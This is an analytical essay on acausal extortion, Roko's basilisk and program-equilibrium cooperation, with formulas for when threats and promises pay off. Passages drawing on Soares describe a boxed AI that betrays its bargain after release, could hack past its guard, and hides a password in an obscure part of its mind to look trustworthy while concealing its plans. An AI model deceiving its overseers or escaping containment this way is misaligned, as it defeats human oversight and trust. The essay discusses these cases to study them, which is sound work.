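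The refusal condition can favor either refusing or giving in. If f is close to zero, a person who refuses loses almost nothing. If the gunman threatens everyone, s and f are both 100%, and refusing is better only when the punishment is less bad than giving in. A person might also face a mixture of threateners, some of whom threaten everyone while the rest predict perfectly. If the punishment is again 100 times as bad as giving in, refusing them all is better only if fewer than 1% of them threaten everyone.

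Targets could avoid this problem by refusing accurate blackmailers and paying careless ones. But then an accurate blackmailer would have a reason to pretend to be careless, or to become careless by deciding never to let its forecasts affect whether it makes a threat. Ellsberg lists both appearing irrational and being irrational among the techniques that make a threat plausible. One proposed answer is to pay only blackmailers who were always irrational and refuse any who became irrational in order to get paid. To apply this rule, a target would need to know a lot about a blackmailer's history, which it cannot learn if the blackmailer is unseen.

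Another participant said the original claim held only if it was common knowledge that the blackmailer simulates its target accurately and makes a threat only when it expects to succeed. Mechanical Blackmail includes this condition. A threatener with an accurate model can tell that someone would refuse, but it may threaten them anyway.

In a model of blackmail discussed at a decision theory workshop, a baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess. Both lose 100 if he reveals it, and she can pay him 10 to keep quiet. If she treats his threat as fixed, her best response is to pay. If he treats her refusal as fixed, his best response is to keep quiet. Each would like to choose a policy and have the other adapt to it, but they can't both have this advantage, even if each has a perfect model of the other.

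Some participants think this makes refusing all blackmail less secure than it sounds. A policy of refusal is like a threat, because the target is telling the blackmailer to leave it alone or see both of them suffer. A blackmailer could adopt a matching policy of making every threat however the target responds, and if it faces a target that always refuses, both suffer. A critic replied that arguments from symmetry work only when the two positions are exactly alike, and that theories such as FDT don't define what happens in these encounters. The critic recalled that some people had been optimistic about extending these theories to allow trade but not blackmail, but knew of no meaningful progress.

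The claim about accurate simulation holds for a threatener that uses its model's forecasts to decide whom to threaten. A threatener that ignores the forecasts would threaten the same people without a model, so it could get the same results without one.

### Targets who might give in

*Is acausal extortion possible?*, written by a newcomer, accepts that a firm commitment to refuse would work in principle. But it objects that humans can't commit to anything with complete certainty, and asks how confident anyone could be that none of their vast number of copies would give in. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome occurs in some branch, so a person gives in somewhere. It concludes that the threat probably has a positive expected value for the blackmailer, however small.

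This conclusion includes what the blackmailer gains from the copies that yield but omits what it loses by punishing the rest. If one copy in a million yields and G is 9K, the blackmailer gains 9K and loses 999,999K. Someone replying to the newcomer made a similar point about the branches of the multiverse and said that people should weight their selves by measure, meaning how much of reality each makes up. A branch of tiny measure in which someone gives in then has little effect on the total.

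A person doesn't have to refuse every time to be a bad target for threats. An act-based threat against someone who would give in with probability e benefits the threatener on average only when e exceeds K/(G + K), where G is the threatener's gain if the person gives in and K is its loss if the person refuses. If G is 9K, anyone who refuses more than 90% of the time is a bad target. If G is 99K, the person must refuse more than 99% of the time. A person with a small enough chance of giving in is therefore still protected against a threatener that estimates e accurately and takes K into account.

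But the objection succeeds if punishment takes few enough resources. A threatener that spends only a ten-millionth of G on each punishment gains more than it spends even if only one copy in a million yields. Herley makes the same point about spam, where attacks cost almost nothing, so there is little reason not to attack everyone. A civilisation with vast resources might be able to punish simulated people using very little of them, but that expense has to be compared with G, and one person's compliance might be worth very little to such a civilisation.

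The relevant value of e is the probability that someone would give in when actually threatened. A person may sincerely intend never to pay a blackmailer and then pay when the letter arrives. A model based on what people say about themselves would miss this, but an accurate simulation would include the letter and predict the payment. Declaring a policy of refusal therefore doesn't protect someone from an accurate modeller if they would still give in when threatened.

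In the discussion of *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a commenter argued that a superhuman predictor that makes a threat must have calculated some probability that the target will accept. Another replied that knowing the target might accept is different from carrying out the threat if they don't. The first argument also needs a threshold for that probability. A profit-seeking predictor would threaten someone only if it put the probability above K/(G + K). Receiving a threat from it is therefore evidence that it considers the person fairly likely to yield, but merely imagining a threat is not.

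### A general threat and a threat to one person

A general threat applies to everyone in a population, so a threatener that can see what people do only needs to know how many would yield, not which ones. A model of the average person may be enough for that. If 1% would yield, the threat is worth making when G exceeds 99K, even if the model is completely wrong about a particular person.

Refusing doesn't protect the person who refuses here, since the threatener doesn't exclude anyone. Refusal can still protect people as a group. If the share who yield falls from 1% to 0.5%, G has to exceed 199K, and the threatener may give up. But everyone shares that benefit, while each refuser alone suffers the punishment for refusing if the threatener doesn't give up. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that responses to a threat can also send signals to others, especially if the same parties may make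 or face threats later. An unseen response can't send a signal in the ordinary way, though other threateners with accurate models might still account for it.

A threat aimed at one person requires more knowledge of the target. If the threatener knows only that 1% of people yield, it must assume this person has a 1% chance of yielding, so the threat is worth making only if G exceeds 99K, the same threshold as for anyone else. If G equals K, the threatener needs evidence that raises the chance above 50%. That evidence must show how this person differs from the average, such as in how they behave under pressure or how much they fear the punishment. Ellsberg stresses that estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, so the threatener can't infer them from the size of the demand.

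An acausal threatener's model must also be right about what the target believes. In the replies to *Is acausal extortion possible?*, one commenter said the alien's targets would need to conceive of it in enough detail to know its values, and to realize that it might copy them and torture the copies. They would also have to see this as a reason to obey, in case they were copies themselves. He added that it made no sense to blackmail people who didn't know what the blackmailer wanted. The newcomer answered that the demand could be anything, even flushing a straw down a toilet at 3 am. That makes the threatener's problem worse, because a person who can imagine every possible demand is no more likely to carry out the right one.

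Another commenter argued that the alien couldn't learn about a particular person, because reading the faint traces that one quantum branch leaves in another would take more computing power than physics allows. He gave no calculation. Even if he is right, the alien could still work out from general principles what sorts of people probably exist and threaten them as a group.

The alien would then have only a model of the average person and no way to see who had complied. Such a model makes the same forecast for everyone, so the alien would punish either the whole group or nobody. Yielding would not reduce a person's chance of punishment, and their D would be zero, unless their choice was tied to the average person's through shared reasoning.

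## How well a person must model the threatener

A threatener may know its target perfectly and still have no reason to carry out a threat, because that depends largely on what the target knows about the threatener. In the example from LessWrong's wiki, Bob can influence Alice before he exists because she has his exact source code and is certain that he will run one day.

### What changes when Alice knows less

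If Bob follows CDT, he would not punish Alice, and she could tell this from his code. If he follows UDT, or Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory (TDT), he takes into account that Alice's model of him was in effect a copy of his own program, so it made the same decision he makes now. If his program spared people who left him nothing, Alice would have seen that and kept her money. Punishing people who don't pay is therefore part of the policy that gets him paid.

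Now suppose Alice has only a vague idea of Bob. She has heard that some future program might punish people who leave it nothing. This may frighten her, perhaps into paying. But she didn't get her idea of Bob from his code, so it would be the same if the real Bob never punished anyone. Bob's only reason to punish was that his decision affected what Alice expects. Here it doesn't, so he can spare everyone who refused without losing any payments.

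At the other extreme, neither player in the Slate Star Codex example could bluff, because the other would see the bluff in the simulated brain.

### Why a blackmailer would prefer to bluff

Yudkowsky made this argument briefly in his 2010 reply to Roko. He told people not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in sufficient detail, writing that doing so is the only thing that could give the blackmailers a motive to follow through.

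In its 2014 article, *Slate* concluded that, for someone committed to TDT, thinking about this kind of trade makes it more likely to happen. The article left out the condition that the person must model the blackmailer in enough detail. If Yudkowsky is right, someone who thinks about the blackmailer for years without learning how it makes decisions gives it no motive to blackmail them.

He explained the reasoning on Reddit in 2014. A blackmailing AI would much prefer that people believe its threat without it using any resources to carry the threat out. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by convincing the other player that they will cooperate in return and then defecting. The blackmailer defects by not punishing the people who refused its demands.

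The target needs very strong knowledge of the blackmailer to rule this out. Yudkowsky thought two AIs with such knowledge of each other, both eager to cooperate, might manage it. He didn't think a human could, and he asked why anyone would make the effort just to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats.

He added that there were other obstacles but would not describe them, in case someone found a way around them. Nobody can assess unpublished arguments, so they shouldn't count for much either way.

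### The follow-through condition

Suppose again that the threatener gains G from each person who complies and loses K by punishing each person who refuses. Let p be the probability that a person complies with a real threat, and let p − d be the probability that they comply with a bluff, so that d is the increase due to the threat being real.

A threatener that follows through can expect pG − (1 − p)K. One that bluffs can expect (p − d)G, since it never punishes anyone. Following through is better when

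dG > (1 − p)K.

If G is 1,000K and people refuse 99% of the time, d has to exceed 0.00099, or about 1 in 1,000. The table shows the threatener's average payoff per person for different values of d.

| Compliance with a real threat | Compliance with a bluff | d | Payoff from following through | Payoff from bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0 | 9.01K | 10K |
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.0005 | 9.01K | 9.5K |
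| 1% | 0.5% | 0.005 | 9.01K | 5K |
| 1% | 0% | 0.01 | 9.01K | 0 |

In the top row, people can't tell a real threat from a bluff, so punishing them is a waste. Raising G doesn't change this, because a threatener that gains a million times K from each person who complies would gain just as much if it never punished anyone.

When people never comply with a bluff, d equals p and the condition becomes p > K/(G + K). This is the threshold for a profitable act-based threat, so that threshold assumes that targets can always recognise a bluff.

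A commenter on a LessWrong post about acausal extortion asked why an AI couldn't simply reason that punishment slightly raises the probability of cooperation. A slight rise would be enough, since d only has to exceed 1 in 1,000 here. But the person has already acted by the time the AI punishes them, so the punishment can't frighten them into complying. It can make a difference only if the person's earlier model of the AI would have been different had the AI been bluffing.

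Ordinary blackmailers have another reason to follow through. A gangster who burns down one shop frightens the owners of other shops, who can see the damage without modeling his mind. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a one-shot case in which the threatener makes a threat, the target gives in or refuses, and the threatener then follows through or doesn't. In that case, following through can't influence any later target. The same is true for a distant AI that punishes simulated people where no future target can see it.

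A threatener could try to save resources by punishing only some refusers. The LessWrong post *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, by the user Horosphere, argues that the usual objections to Roko's idea are inconclusive. It suggests something similar, that the AI could arrange to punish people only in universes with some rare, randomly distributed property.

If the AI punishes only one refuser in 1,000, the resources it expects to use on punishment fall by a factor of 1,000. But if compliance rises in proportion to the chance of punishment, the extra compliance falls by the same factor, and the condition hardly changes. People would also have to distinguish an AI that punishes one refuser in 1,000 from one that punishes nobody, which is presumably harder than recognising one that always punishes.

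The condition doesn't apply to a threatener that enjoys punishing people, because then K is negative and it needs no other reason to punish them. But obeying such a threatener is pointless unless it enjoys punishing only those who refuse.

When a threat targets a whole population, d is an average across its members. If 1% of people could recognise a bluff and would comply only with a real threat, while everyone else always refused, d would be 0.01. The threatener in the example would then follow through, and it might punish people who had no idea whether the threat was real. Ignorance fully protects a person only if the threatener can leave them out, or if too few other people can tell a real threat from a bluff.

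A similar condition applies to promises. Suppose the threatener is instead a trading partner that uses K in resources to reward each person who complies. The partner does better to keep its promise than to break it when dG > pK. If 1% comply and G is 1,000K, d only has to exceed 1 in 100,000, because the partner has few people to reward, whereas a threatener would have many to punish. When d is zero, the partner does better to break its promise, just as the threatener does better to bluff.

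### Recognising a bluff

Nate Soares uses a promise to explain why a plausible guess about an AI's character isn't enough. In his example, a person has a paperclip-making AI in a box and wants to release it only if it will later give humanity half the universe. Soares sets aside his expectation that a real AI would hack its way past any human guard. The person inspects the AI, decides it looks like the kind of agent that honours bargains, and gives it a 50% chance of doing so. A quarter of the universe on average seems like a good deal, so they release it.

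Much later, the AI considers whether to give up half the universe. It can see that the person was guessing and would have released a treacherous AI that looked the same. Giving up half would not have made its release any more likely, so it keeps everything.

The person's 50% estimate could have been perfectly calibrated even if they couldn't tell honest AIs from treacherous ones. If half of all such AIs kept their bargains, someone who always said 50% would be right on average. To give the AI a reason to keep its bargain in this case, the person would have to release honest AIs more than twice as often as treacherous ones, because keeping it halves what the AI gains from its release.

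Partial understanding may not help either. Soares imagines an AI that keeps a few parts of its mind too obscure for humans to follow. It hides a password there and cooperates only with those who can read it, such as a superintelligent alien. A human who understood the rest of the AI would find nothing wrong and be betrayed anyway. An AI that wants to trade has a reason to make itself readable, but a stronger reason to appear readable while hiding its real plans.

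Horosphere earlier asked on LessWrong for an extremely strong argument that acausal extortion doesn't work. One respondent answered that nobody can model a superintelligence nearly well enough to tell whether it must punish people to get what it wants or only pretends it will. For the extortion to work, the person would have to be able to tell, and the AI would have to know that they could. The respondent added that someone who had done nothing resembling mathematics on the question was nowhere near this point.

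In an earlier argument, mentioned in the same answer, someone asked Soares whether a superintelligence could push the relevant probability below about 1 in 10²⁴, and he replied, "Flatly: yes."

The AI doesn't usually need to be that certain. It would use its own estimate of d, averaged over its uncertainty about the person. If it gives someone a one-in-a-million chance of being able to recognise a bluff, its estimate of d for that person is at most one in a million, and bluffing is far better when G is 1,000K. It would need something like Soares's certainty only if G were about 10²⁴ times K.

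The LessWrong moderator Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, agrees that humans can't model an AI well enough. He thinks making a specific, conditional deal with an AI by simulating it would take an enormous brain, and says he would want one at least the size of a planet. This is a guess and may be too demanding, since *acausal normalcy* argues that agents can rely on proofs instead of simulations. His point that vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't count is sounder, because a vague image is the same whether or not the AI would punish anyone.

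Raemon says that the moderators hear from a worried new user about once a month, and that more explanation seldom satisfies these users because they then worry about a case it didn't cover. He suggests sleep, exercise, friends or a therapist instead, though he says he doesn't know what works.

One commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what happens once advanced AI exists. The argument that such extortion fails depends on how little unaided humans can know about a distant mind, so it may not apply to an AI acting for humans, which might know more.

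### Whether a simple model is enough

Horosphere replied to the answer about modelling that high fidelity might not be needed. Horosphere said Yudkowsky had suggested that it would be rational to cooperate with a paperclip maximiser from another universe, and concluded that poor fidelity couldn't rule out acausal trade by itself. But Horosphere remembered Yudkowsky saying only that he "didn't say you should defect", which is weaker than recommending cooperation.

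*Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* makes a better case. Most of a superintelligent mind has nothing to do with whether it punishes a particular human. That decision might depend on a short argument: if people expect the AI to punish them for not helping to create it, more of them will help, so it should punish those who don't. A human can understand this argument as well as the AI can. If the AI acts on it, the human has modelled everything that matters to the decision without knowing anything else about the AI.

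A person can predict what someone will do without modeling their mind in detail. For example, a pedestrian can predict that a bus will stop at a red light without knowing anything about the driver's childhood. In Mechanical Blackmail, a target who can read the blackmailer's program and check that nobody can stop it does not need to model the blackmailer's mind.

By the post's own account, however, an AI could work through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then discard the conclusion. If two AIs both conclude from the argument that they should punish people, but only one acts on that conclusion, a human who models only the argument will predict punishment from both. The human has modeled the argument exactly but can't distinguish the threat from the bluff, so d is zero.

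Horosphere grants that this trick might work under EDT, where the AI could treat having gone through the argument as evidence that a human once did the same, and then spare everyone. But the post gives three reasons why it might still fail.

One objection to this bluff is that a human could discover it only by understanding that the sealed-off reasoning doesn't control the AI's behaviour, which would defeat the bluff's purpose. But the bluff is meant to go undiscovered, in which case the AI may get what it wants without punishing anyone. A human who sees through it will refuse, but the AI still gains nothing by punishing them afterwards.

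The post also says that under a logical decision theory, the same reasoning determines both what the human should expect and what the AI should do. So if the AI can discard the argument, the human was wrong to think it sound. This is true, but it undermines the claim that a simple model is enough, because the human has to know whether the AI can discard the argument to know whether it is sound, and that depends on the rest of the AI's mind.

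Finally, the AI might be unable to consider the idea without its thought being logically connected to the human's, but that wouldn't guarantee a connection between the human's thought and what the AI does. A novelist can follow a blackmailer's reasoning to the end without blackmailing anyone. A commenter on Raemon's post pointed out that understanding a decision theory in detail is different from implementing it.

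A person who knows only the short argument also can't tell what a particular AI will decide. According to the post, a decision to punish people would be self-confirming, and a decision not to might be too. An AI might have a reason to punish people if they expect it to, but it has none if nobody expects punishment.

Horosphere thinks the answer is more likely to be yes, because many people remain disturbed by the idea even after hearing the objections. But their fear doesn't depend on what any AI will decide. It may make them more likely to comply with a bluff, which would give the AI less reason to carry out the threat, because it could get the same compliance without doing so.

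A model of the threatener therefore needs to include only the parts of its mind that turn the argument into an act or could stop that act, which may be a small part of it. But a person would have to check the rest of the mind to know that nothing else could interfere, and Soares's hidden password shows how a small part they missed could reverse the result.

### Knowing what the threatener wants

Even a person who knew that a threat was real would have to work out what the threatener wanted them to do, because an acausal blackmailer can't state its demand as an ordinary one does.

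Suppose people give in to 1% of real threats and never to bluffs. Then d is 0.01, ten times what the threatener needs in the earlier example. But if those who give in have only a one-in-100 chance of guessing what the threatener wants them to do, the threat raises the threatener's chance of getting it by 0.0001. That is a tenth of what it needs, so following through is no longer worthwhile, even though people can recognise a bluff perfectly.

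The LessWrong user interstice raised the problem of unknown demands in answer to Horosphere's question, and added that different AIs might make opposite demands, so that obeying one would mean disobeying another.

Horosphere replied that ignorance about details doesn't imply ignorance about everything. Someone who can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can still predict that it would rather lose a pawn than a queen. Similarly, an AI would probably prefer to exist. Interstice answered that people have a good theory of chess and a lot of experience with it, but they have neither for acausal bargaining between superintelligences. Horosphere countered that the rules of chess alone are enough to predict that Stockfish would rather keep its queen.

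Horosphere is probably right that some preferences are easier to guess than others. For example, an AI with goals will usually achieve more of them if it exists. But this doesn't tell a person which of many possible AIs to help, or how to help it. Interstice pointed out that making one AI more likely makes another less likely. Horosphere thought that a slightly different superintelligence might regard itself as almost the same being as the first. Interstice replied that an AI would then have no reason to threaten someone whose actions can only change it slightly. Horosphere answered that it might still care about tiny changes in its chance of controlling the future. The threat would then depend on very large stakes and very small probabilities.

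In another LessWrong discussion, a critic imagined an AI on Earth called TOM and a superintelligence elsewhere in the multiverse, called EGBERT, that runs a trillion simulations of TOM. The critic asked how TOM could know that EGBERT exists or what it wants. Someone suggested that TOM could notice hints, as people do when others aren't being honest with them.

The critic replied that the original TOM can't receive hints from EGBERT, because nothing passes between them. The simulated TOMs can't receive any either if they are to remain identical to the original. A TOM that gets a real hint must therefore be one of the simulations. EGBERT controls that TOM's world, so TOM has an ordinary reason to care what EGBERT wants, and the threat is not acausal.

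## Proofs and simple models in place of full simulations

If two parties each rely on a full simulation of the other, each simulation must contain another simulation, and so on, so the simulations may never finish. This would prevent a deal even if both parties could model each other perfectly.

Economists and computer scientists study the problem with "program games", in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used here, both players get 1 if both programs defect. A program that cooperates takes 1 from its own player and gives the other player 3, so both players get 3 if both programs cooperate. If only one program cooperates, its player gets 0 and the other player gets 4.

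An obvious program for this game runs the opponent's program and copies its move. This works if only one player submits it, because the other player then does best by submitting a program that cooperates. If both submit it, each program runs the other forever.

Another program, which dates from the 1980s, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, without running the opponent's code. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, a trivial change to one copy, such as an added comment, breaks the cooperation. Strangers who can't talk beforehand are unlikely to write identical code.

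### A small chance of cooperating outright

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that ends the regress. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

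Suppose both players submit this program with ε at 0.1. Each program, whether run directly or simulated, has a 10% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise simulates the other. The resulting chain averages nine simulations, with a 12% chance of reaching 20 and a 0.5% chance of reaching 50. The last program in the chain cooperates, every program above it copies that move, and both players get 3.

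Oesterheld's program always cooperates with cooperators and cooperates with defectors 10% of the time, so its discrimination D is 0.9. A program that always defects gets 4 when Oesterheld's program cooperates and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.3. The threshold c/g is one third in this game, and D falls to that level when ε, the probability of cooperating outright, reaches two-thirds. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit for these payoffs.

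All this assumes exact simulations. If each simulation gets the move wrong 5% of the time, errors build up along the chain, and the two programs cooperate only about 76% of the time. Raising ε to 0.5 shortens the chain and raises cooperation to about 95%, but it also raises the average payoff of a program that always defects from 1.4 to 2.6. Parties with poor models of each other therefore have to cooperate without checking more often, which makes them easier to exploit.

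In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) raised another weakness. The program also cooperates with opponents that would cooperate whatever it did, such as, in Oesterheld's example, a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The simulation shows what the opponent does, but not what it would have done if the program had defected, and D depends on both. Oesterheld replied that defecting against such an opponent is risky if a clever player might have submitted it, since that player's other programs might check how it was treated. He agreed that a principled way to exploit unconditional cooperators would be desirable, but said it was hard to find.

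With three players, if each program simulates both of the others 90% of the time, each simulation starts 1.8 more on average, so the process may never end. A program could pick one opponent at random to simulate, but if it saw that opponent defect, it couldn't tell whether the opponent was cheating or punishing the third player for cheating.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program stops if the first number is below ε. Otherwise it removes that number and passes the rest of the list to its simulations, so every branch stops at the same depth. Without a shared list, two players may simulate different histories. If only one of them sees the third player cheat, they fail to punish her together. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation without a shared list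 can't sustain every outcome that programs could sustain if they were able to compare code. Parties in separate universes have no obvious way to agree on a random list.

### Arguments that prove themselves

Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* that short proofs can also end the regress if each party's argument about the other supports itself. The simplest example is a program that searches for a proof of the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and cooperates if it finds one. When it faces a copy of itself whose code differs only in spacing, both halves of the sentence describe the same calculation, so the proof is easy.

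It is less obvious what happens with a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. If two such programs meet, each seems to need the other's conclusion first. But they do cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. Each program searches for proofs, so it finds one that its opponent cooperates.
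3. Each program therefore cooperates, and P is true.
4. These steps prove the sentence "if P has a proof, P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, if a logical system can prove that sentence about a statement, it can prove the statement itself. So P has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

A logical system can't prove its own reliability in general, so it can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" only for some statements P. This makes the last step surprising, because the sentence looks like something one could assert about any statement.

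A real program can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* shows that the result still holds if each program checks only proofs up to a length limit, provided the limit is high enough. The two programs don't need the same limit.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains a simpler argument based on a result by James Payor. Let x mean "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x mean "x has a proof". Critch calls a group trustworthy if □x → x, that is, if a proof that everyone will cooperate guarantees that they do. Payor's lemma is that if a logical system proves □(□x → x) → x, it also proves x. In words, if everyone cooperates once there is a proof that the group is trustworthy, then everyone cooperates. The proof has six steps:

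1. If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy, since a group that cooperates anyway also cooperates when there is a proof that it will.
2. So if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, there is also a proof that the group is trustworthy.
3. By assumption, everyone cooperates if there is a proof that the group is trustworthy.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, everyone does. This is what it means for the group to be trustworthy.
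5. The argument so far is itself a proof that the group is trustworthy.
6. By the assumption in step 3, everyone cooperates.

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the group members don't simulate each other. The paper reports that its approach reduces the length and complexity of the proofs by roughly a factor of three compared with earlier approaches. Step 3 contains everything the argument assumes about the members. If one member of a group of three doesn't follow the rule, step 3 may be false, and then the argument gives the other two no reason to expect cooperation.

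Critch's essay applies the same kind of reasoning to norms. He thinks a civilisation should spend less effort bargaining with one distant partner and more working out what civilisations in general would find agreeable. A civilisation can support a norm if it has checked that the norm holds up among others who are checking it the same way. His examples mostly concern boundaries, such as a norm that aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth.

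This requires much less knowledge of any particular partner, because a norm can be based on what very different civilisations have in common. But Critch says that humans break such norms in many ways, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and follow them. So his argument gives some reason to expect agreement about norms, but evidence that others will obey them has to come from elsewhere.

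### What each party must know exactly

Proofs remove the need to model a whole mind, but they require exact knowledge of the rule that links an agent's reasoning to its action. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of two programs that each defect if they can prove that the opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, they defect against each other. Someone who knew only that both programs relied on proofs about each other couldn't tell whether they would cooperate or defect.

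Two players can cooperate even if their programs use quite different methods. Oesterheld shows that his simulating program and the proof-searching programs cooperate with each other. A proof-searching program can prove that the simulator will copy its move. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that the simulator will cooperate, so it cooperates too.

PrudentBot, a more demanding program that also relies on proofs, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and is sufficiently likely to defect against a program that always defects. Oesterheld's simulator with ε at 0.1 defects against such a program 90% of the time. If PrudentBot requires a probability of at least 90%, both programs cooperate and both players get 3. If it requires at least 95%, PrudentBot defects and the simulator cooperates only 10% of the time, so PrudentBot's player gets 1.3 and the simulator's player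 gets 0.9. Both players meant to cooperate, but they couldn't predict which result they would get from a model accurate only to within ten percentage points.

A published program makes exact knowledge possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone can prove what it will output. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. One can still run the network and see what it does. Simulation uses more computation than a short proof but requires less understanding of how the program works.

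As Oesterheld told Filan, people offer neither kind of access. Institutions come closer, because they have constitutions, laws and announced policies, such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists. But a government can abandon a policy when following it becomes painful, and a proof based on the written policy would not account for this.

A proof that allowed for uncertainty about the other party would help. As of May 2026, the wiki entry *Payor's Lemma* still described such a proof as something the lemma might allow, not an established result.

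### When it pays to simulate someone

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer work out when it is worth giving up some payoff to learn exactly what another player will do.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told it to defect, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. If Alice can't simulate the AI, she expects Bobble to cheat and keeps her money in the bank. But suppose Bobble shares the AI's code and Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate it first.

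If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would waste her $7,000. If she never did, Bobble would cheat. In equilibrium, she simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. Alice walking away without checking is also still an equilibrium.

Bobble cheats less when simulation is cheaper, but Alice checks just as often. If the price falls to $1,000, she still simulates five times out of six, and Bobble cheats only 1% of the time. If it rises above $20,000, she never simulates and the deal collapses, even though a simulation would still be perfectly accurate.

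Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that when one player can simulate the other using few enough resources, an outcome that is better for both becomes possible in a broad class of games where the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player. In other games, simulation can help one player at the other's expense. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit.

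Simulation can even harm both sides. Suppose two people could start a successful business together, and one of them would then protect her share of the money with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess would send her partner to jail, so he wouldn't try to steal her share if his model of her were too poor to predict the password. If he could easily simulate her choosing it, he would steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to start the business, and both would lose the profits.

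These results assume that the simulation is perfectly reliable, that the simulated agent can't tell it from reality, and that the code Alice receives is the code that will run. Alice also interacts with Bobble after checking, and Bobble doesn't need to simulate her. Acausal traders never meet, and each has to model the other, so they would have more work to do and more ways to fail.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, consider a simulator that can learn the odds of each act but not the outcome of the other agent's random choice. Alice gains $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects, and a simulation costs $2,000. Bob has no reason to submit a robot that always cooperates, because after simulating, Alice would be willing to trust one that cooperates 83.3% of the time. At that rate,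 trusting the robot gains her nothing on average, so she could not recover the $2,000. She therefore doesn't simulate, and without simulating she walks away.

Even perfect knowledge of the robot's odds wouldn't get Alice a deal here. The option to simulate becomes useful again if she can trust Bob partially, gaining $10,000 if the robot cooperates and losing $25,000 if it defects. She prefers partial trust to full trust when the robot cooperates less than 88.2% of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he keeps the rate at 88.2%. At that rate, full trust is worth about $5,900 to Alice, which is more than the simulation costs. Unpredictable randomness can also make deals possible when they depend on privacy. In the password case, a partner who simulated the woman would learn only that she picks a password at random.

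Even two programs that can read each other's code still need to settle on one of many possible bargains. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld described a game in which each player can take 1 or give the other 3. Programs can sustain an outcome in which one player always gives and the other gives only 60% of the time. The first then averages 1.8 and the second 3.4, both more than the 1 each would get without cooperation. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about theorems that allow so many outcomes, some of them very bad for one side. He said that in some cases only the good outcomes remain if the programs learn only how similar they are, instead of reading each other's code.

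### Cooperation that needs only correlated decisions

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies entirely on similarity between agents, so nobody has to simulate a particular partner or prove anything about one. Oesterheld introduced the idea in 2017, building on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that rational players should cooperate with others who reason as they do. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents considering the same question in much the same way. Under EDT, a person who decides to help these agents achieve their goals gets evidence that many of them have decided to help in return.

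Suppose each agent can give up 1 unit of what it values to produce 3 units of what the others value, spread evenly among them. If a person's decision to take part raises the average chance that the others take part by D, the person can expect to gain 3D and lose 1. Taking part is worthwhile when D exceeds one third. The size of the group doesn't change this threshold, because each member's contribution is spread more thinly in a larger group. A larger group does make the return more predictable if the agents' individual quirks average out.

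The agents don't need the same values, and they gain most when they value different things and each can use few resources to provide something the others want. But they need to respond to the argument for cooperation in similar ways. Agents who follow CDT won't take part. Under FDT, only correlation that comes from shared reasoning counts, and under EDT, self-knowledge can weaken the correlation.

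It is hard to know how much correlation is left. Oesterheld said people seldom face very similar opponents, and that it is hard to tell whether even a brother with the same upbringing is similar enough. Two copies of a language model are a much clearer case. An agent in ECL also has to estimate what the others value, but its own values are only one sample from a very large population.

ECL can't support a deal with a particular partner or a threat against a particular person. The other agents help because of their own reasoning, without checking whether any particular person helped. Someone who refuses can expect a worse result only to the extent that refusing is evidence that others refuse too.

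### Deals with people

To make a deal with a person based on a proof instead of detailed knowledge of their mind, a distant party would need to know exactly what rule the person follows and be assured that nothing will make them break it. Knowing the rule takes far less information than copying a brain, but the assurance may be just as hard to get. People forget, change their minds and give in to pressure, and ruling all of that out requires knowing a great deal about the rest of the mind.

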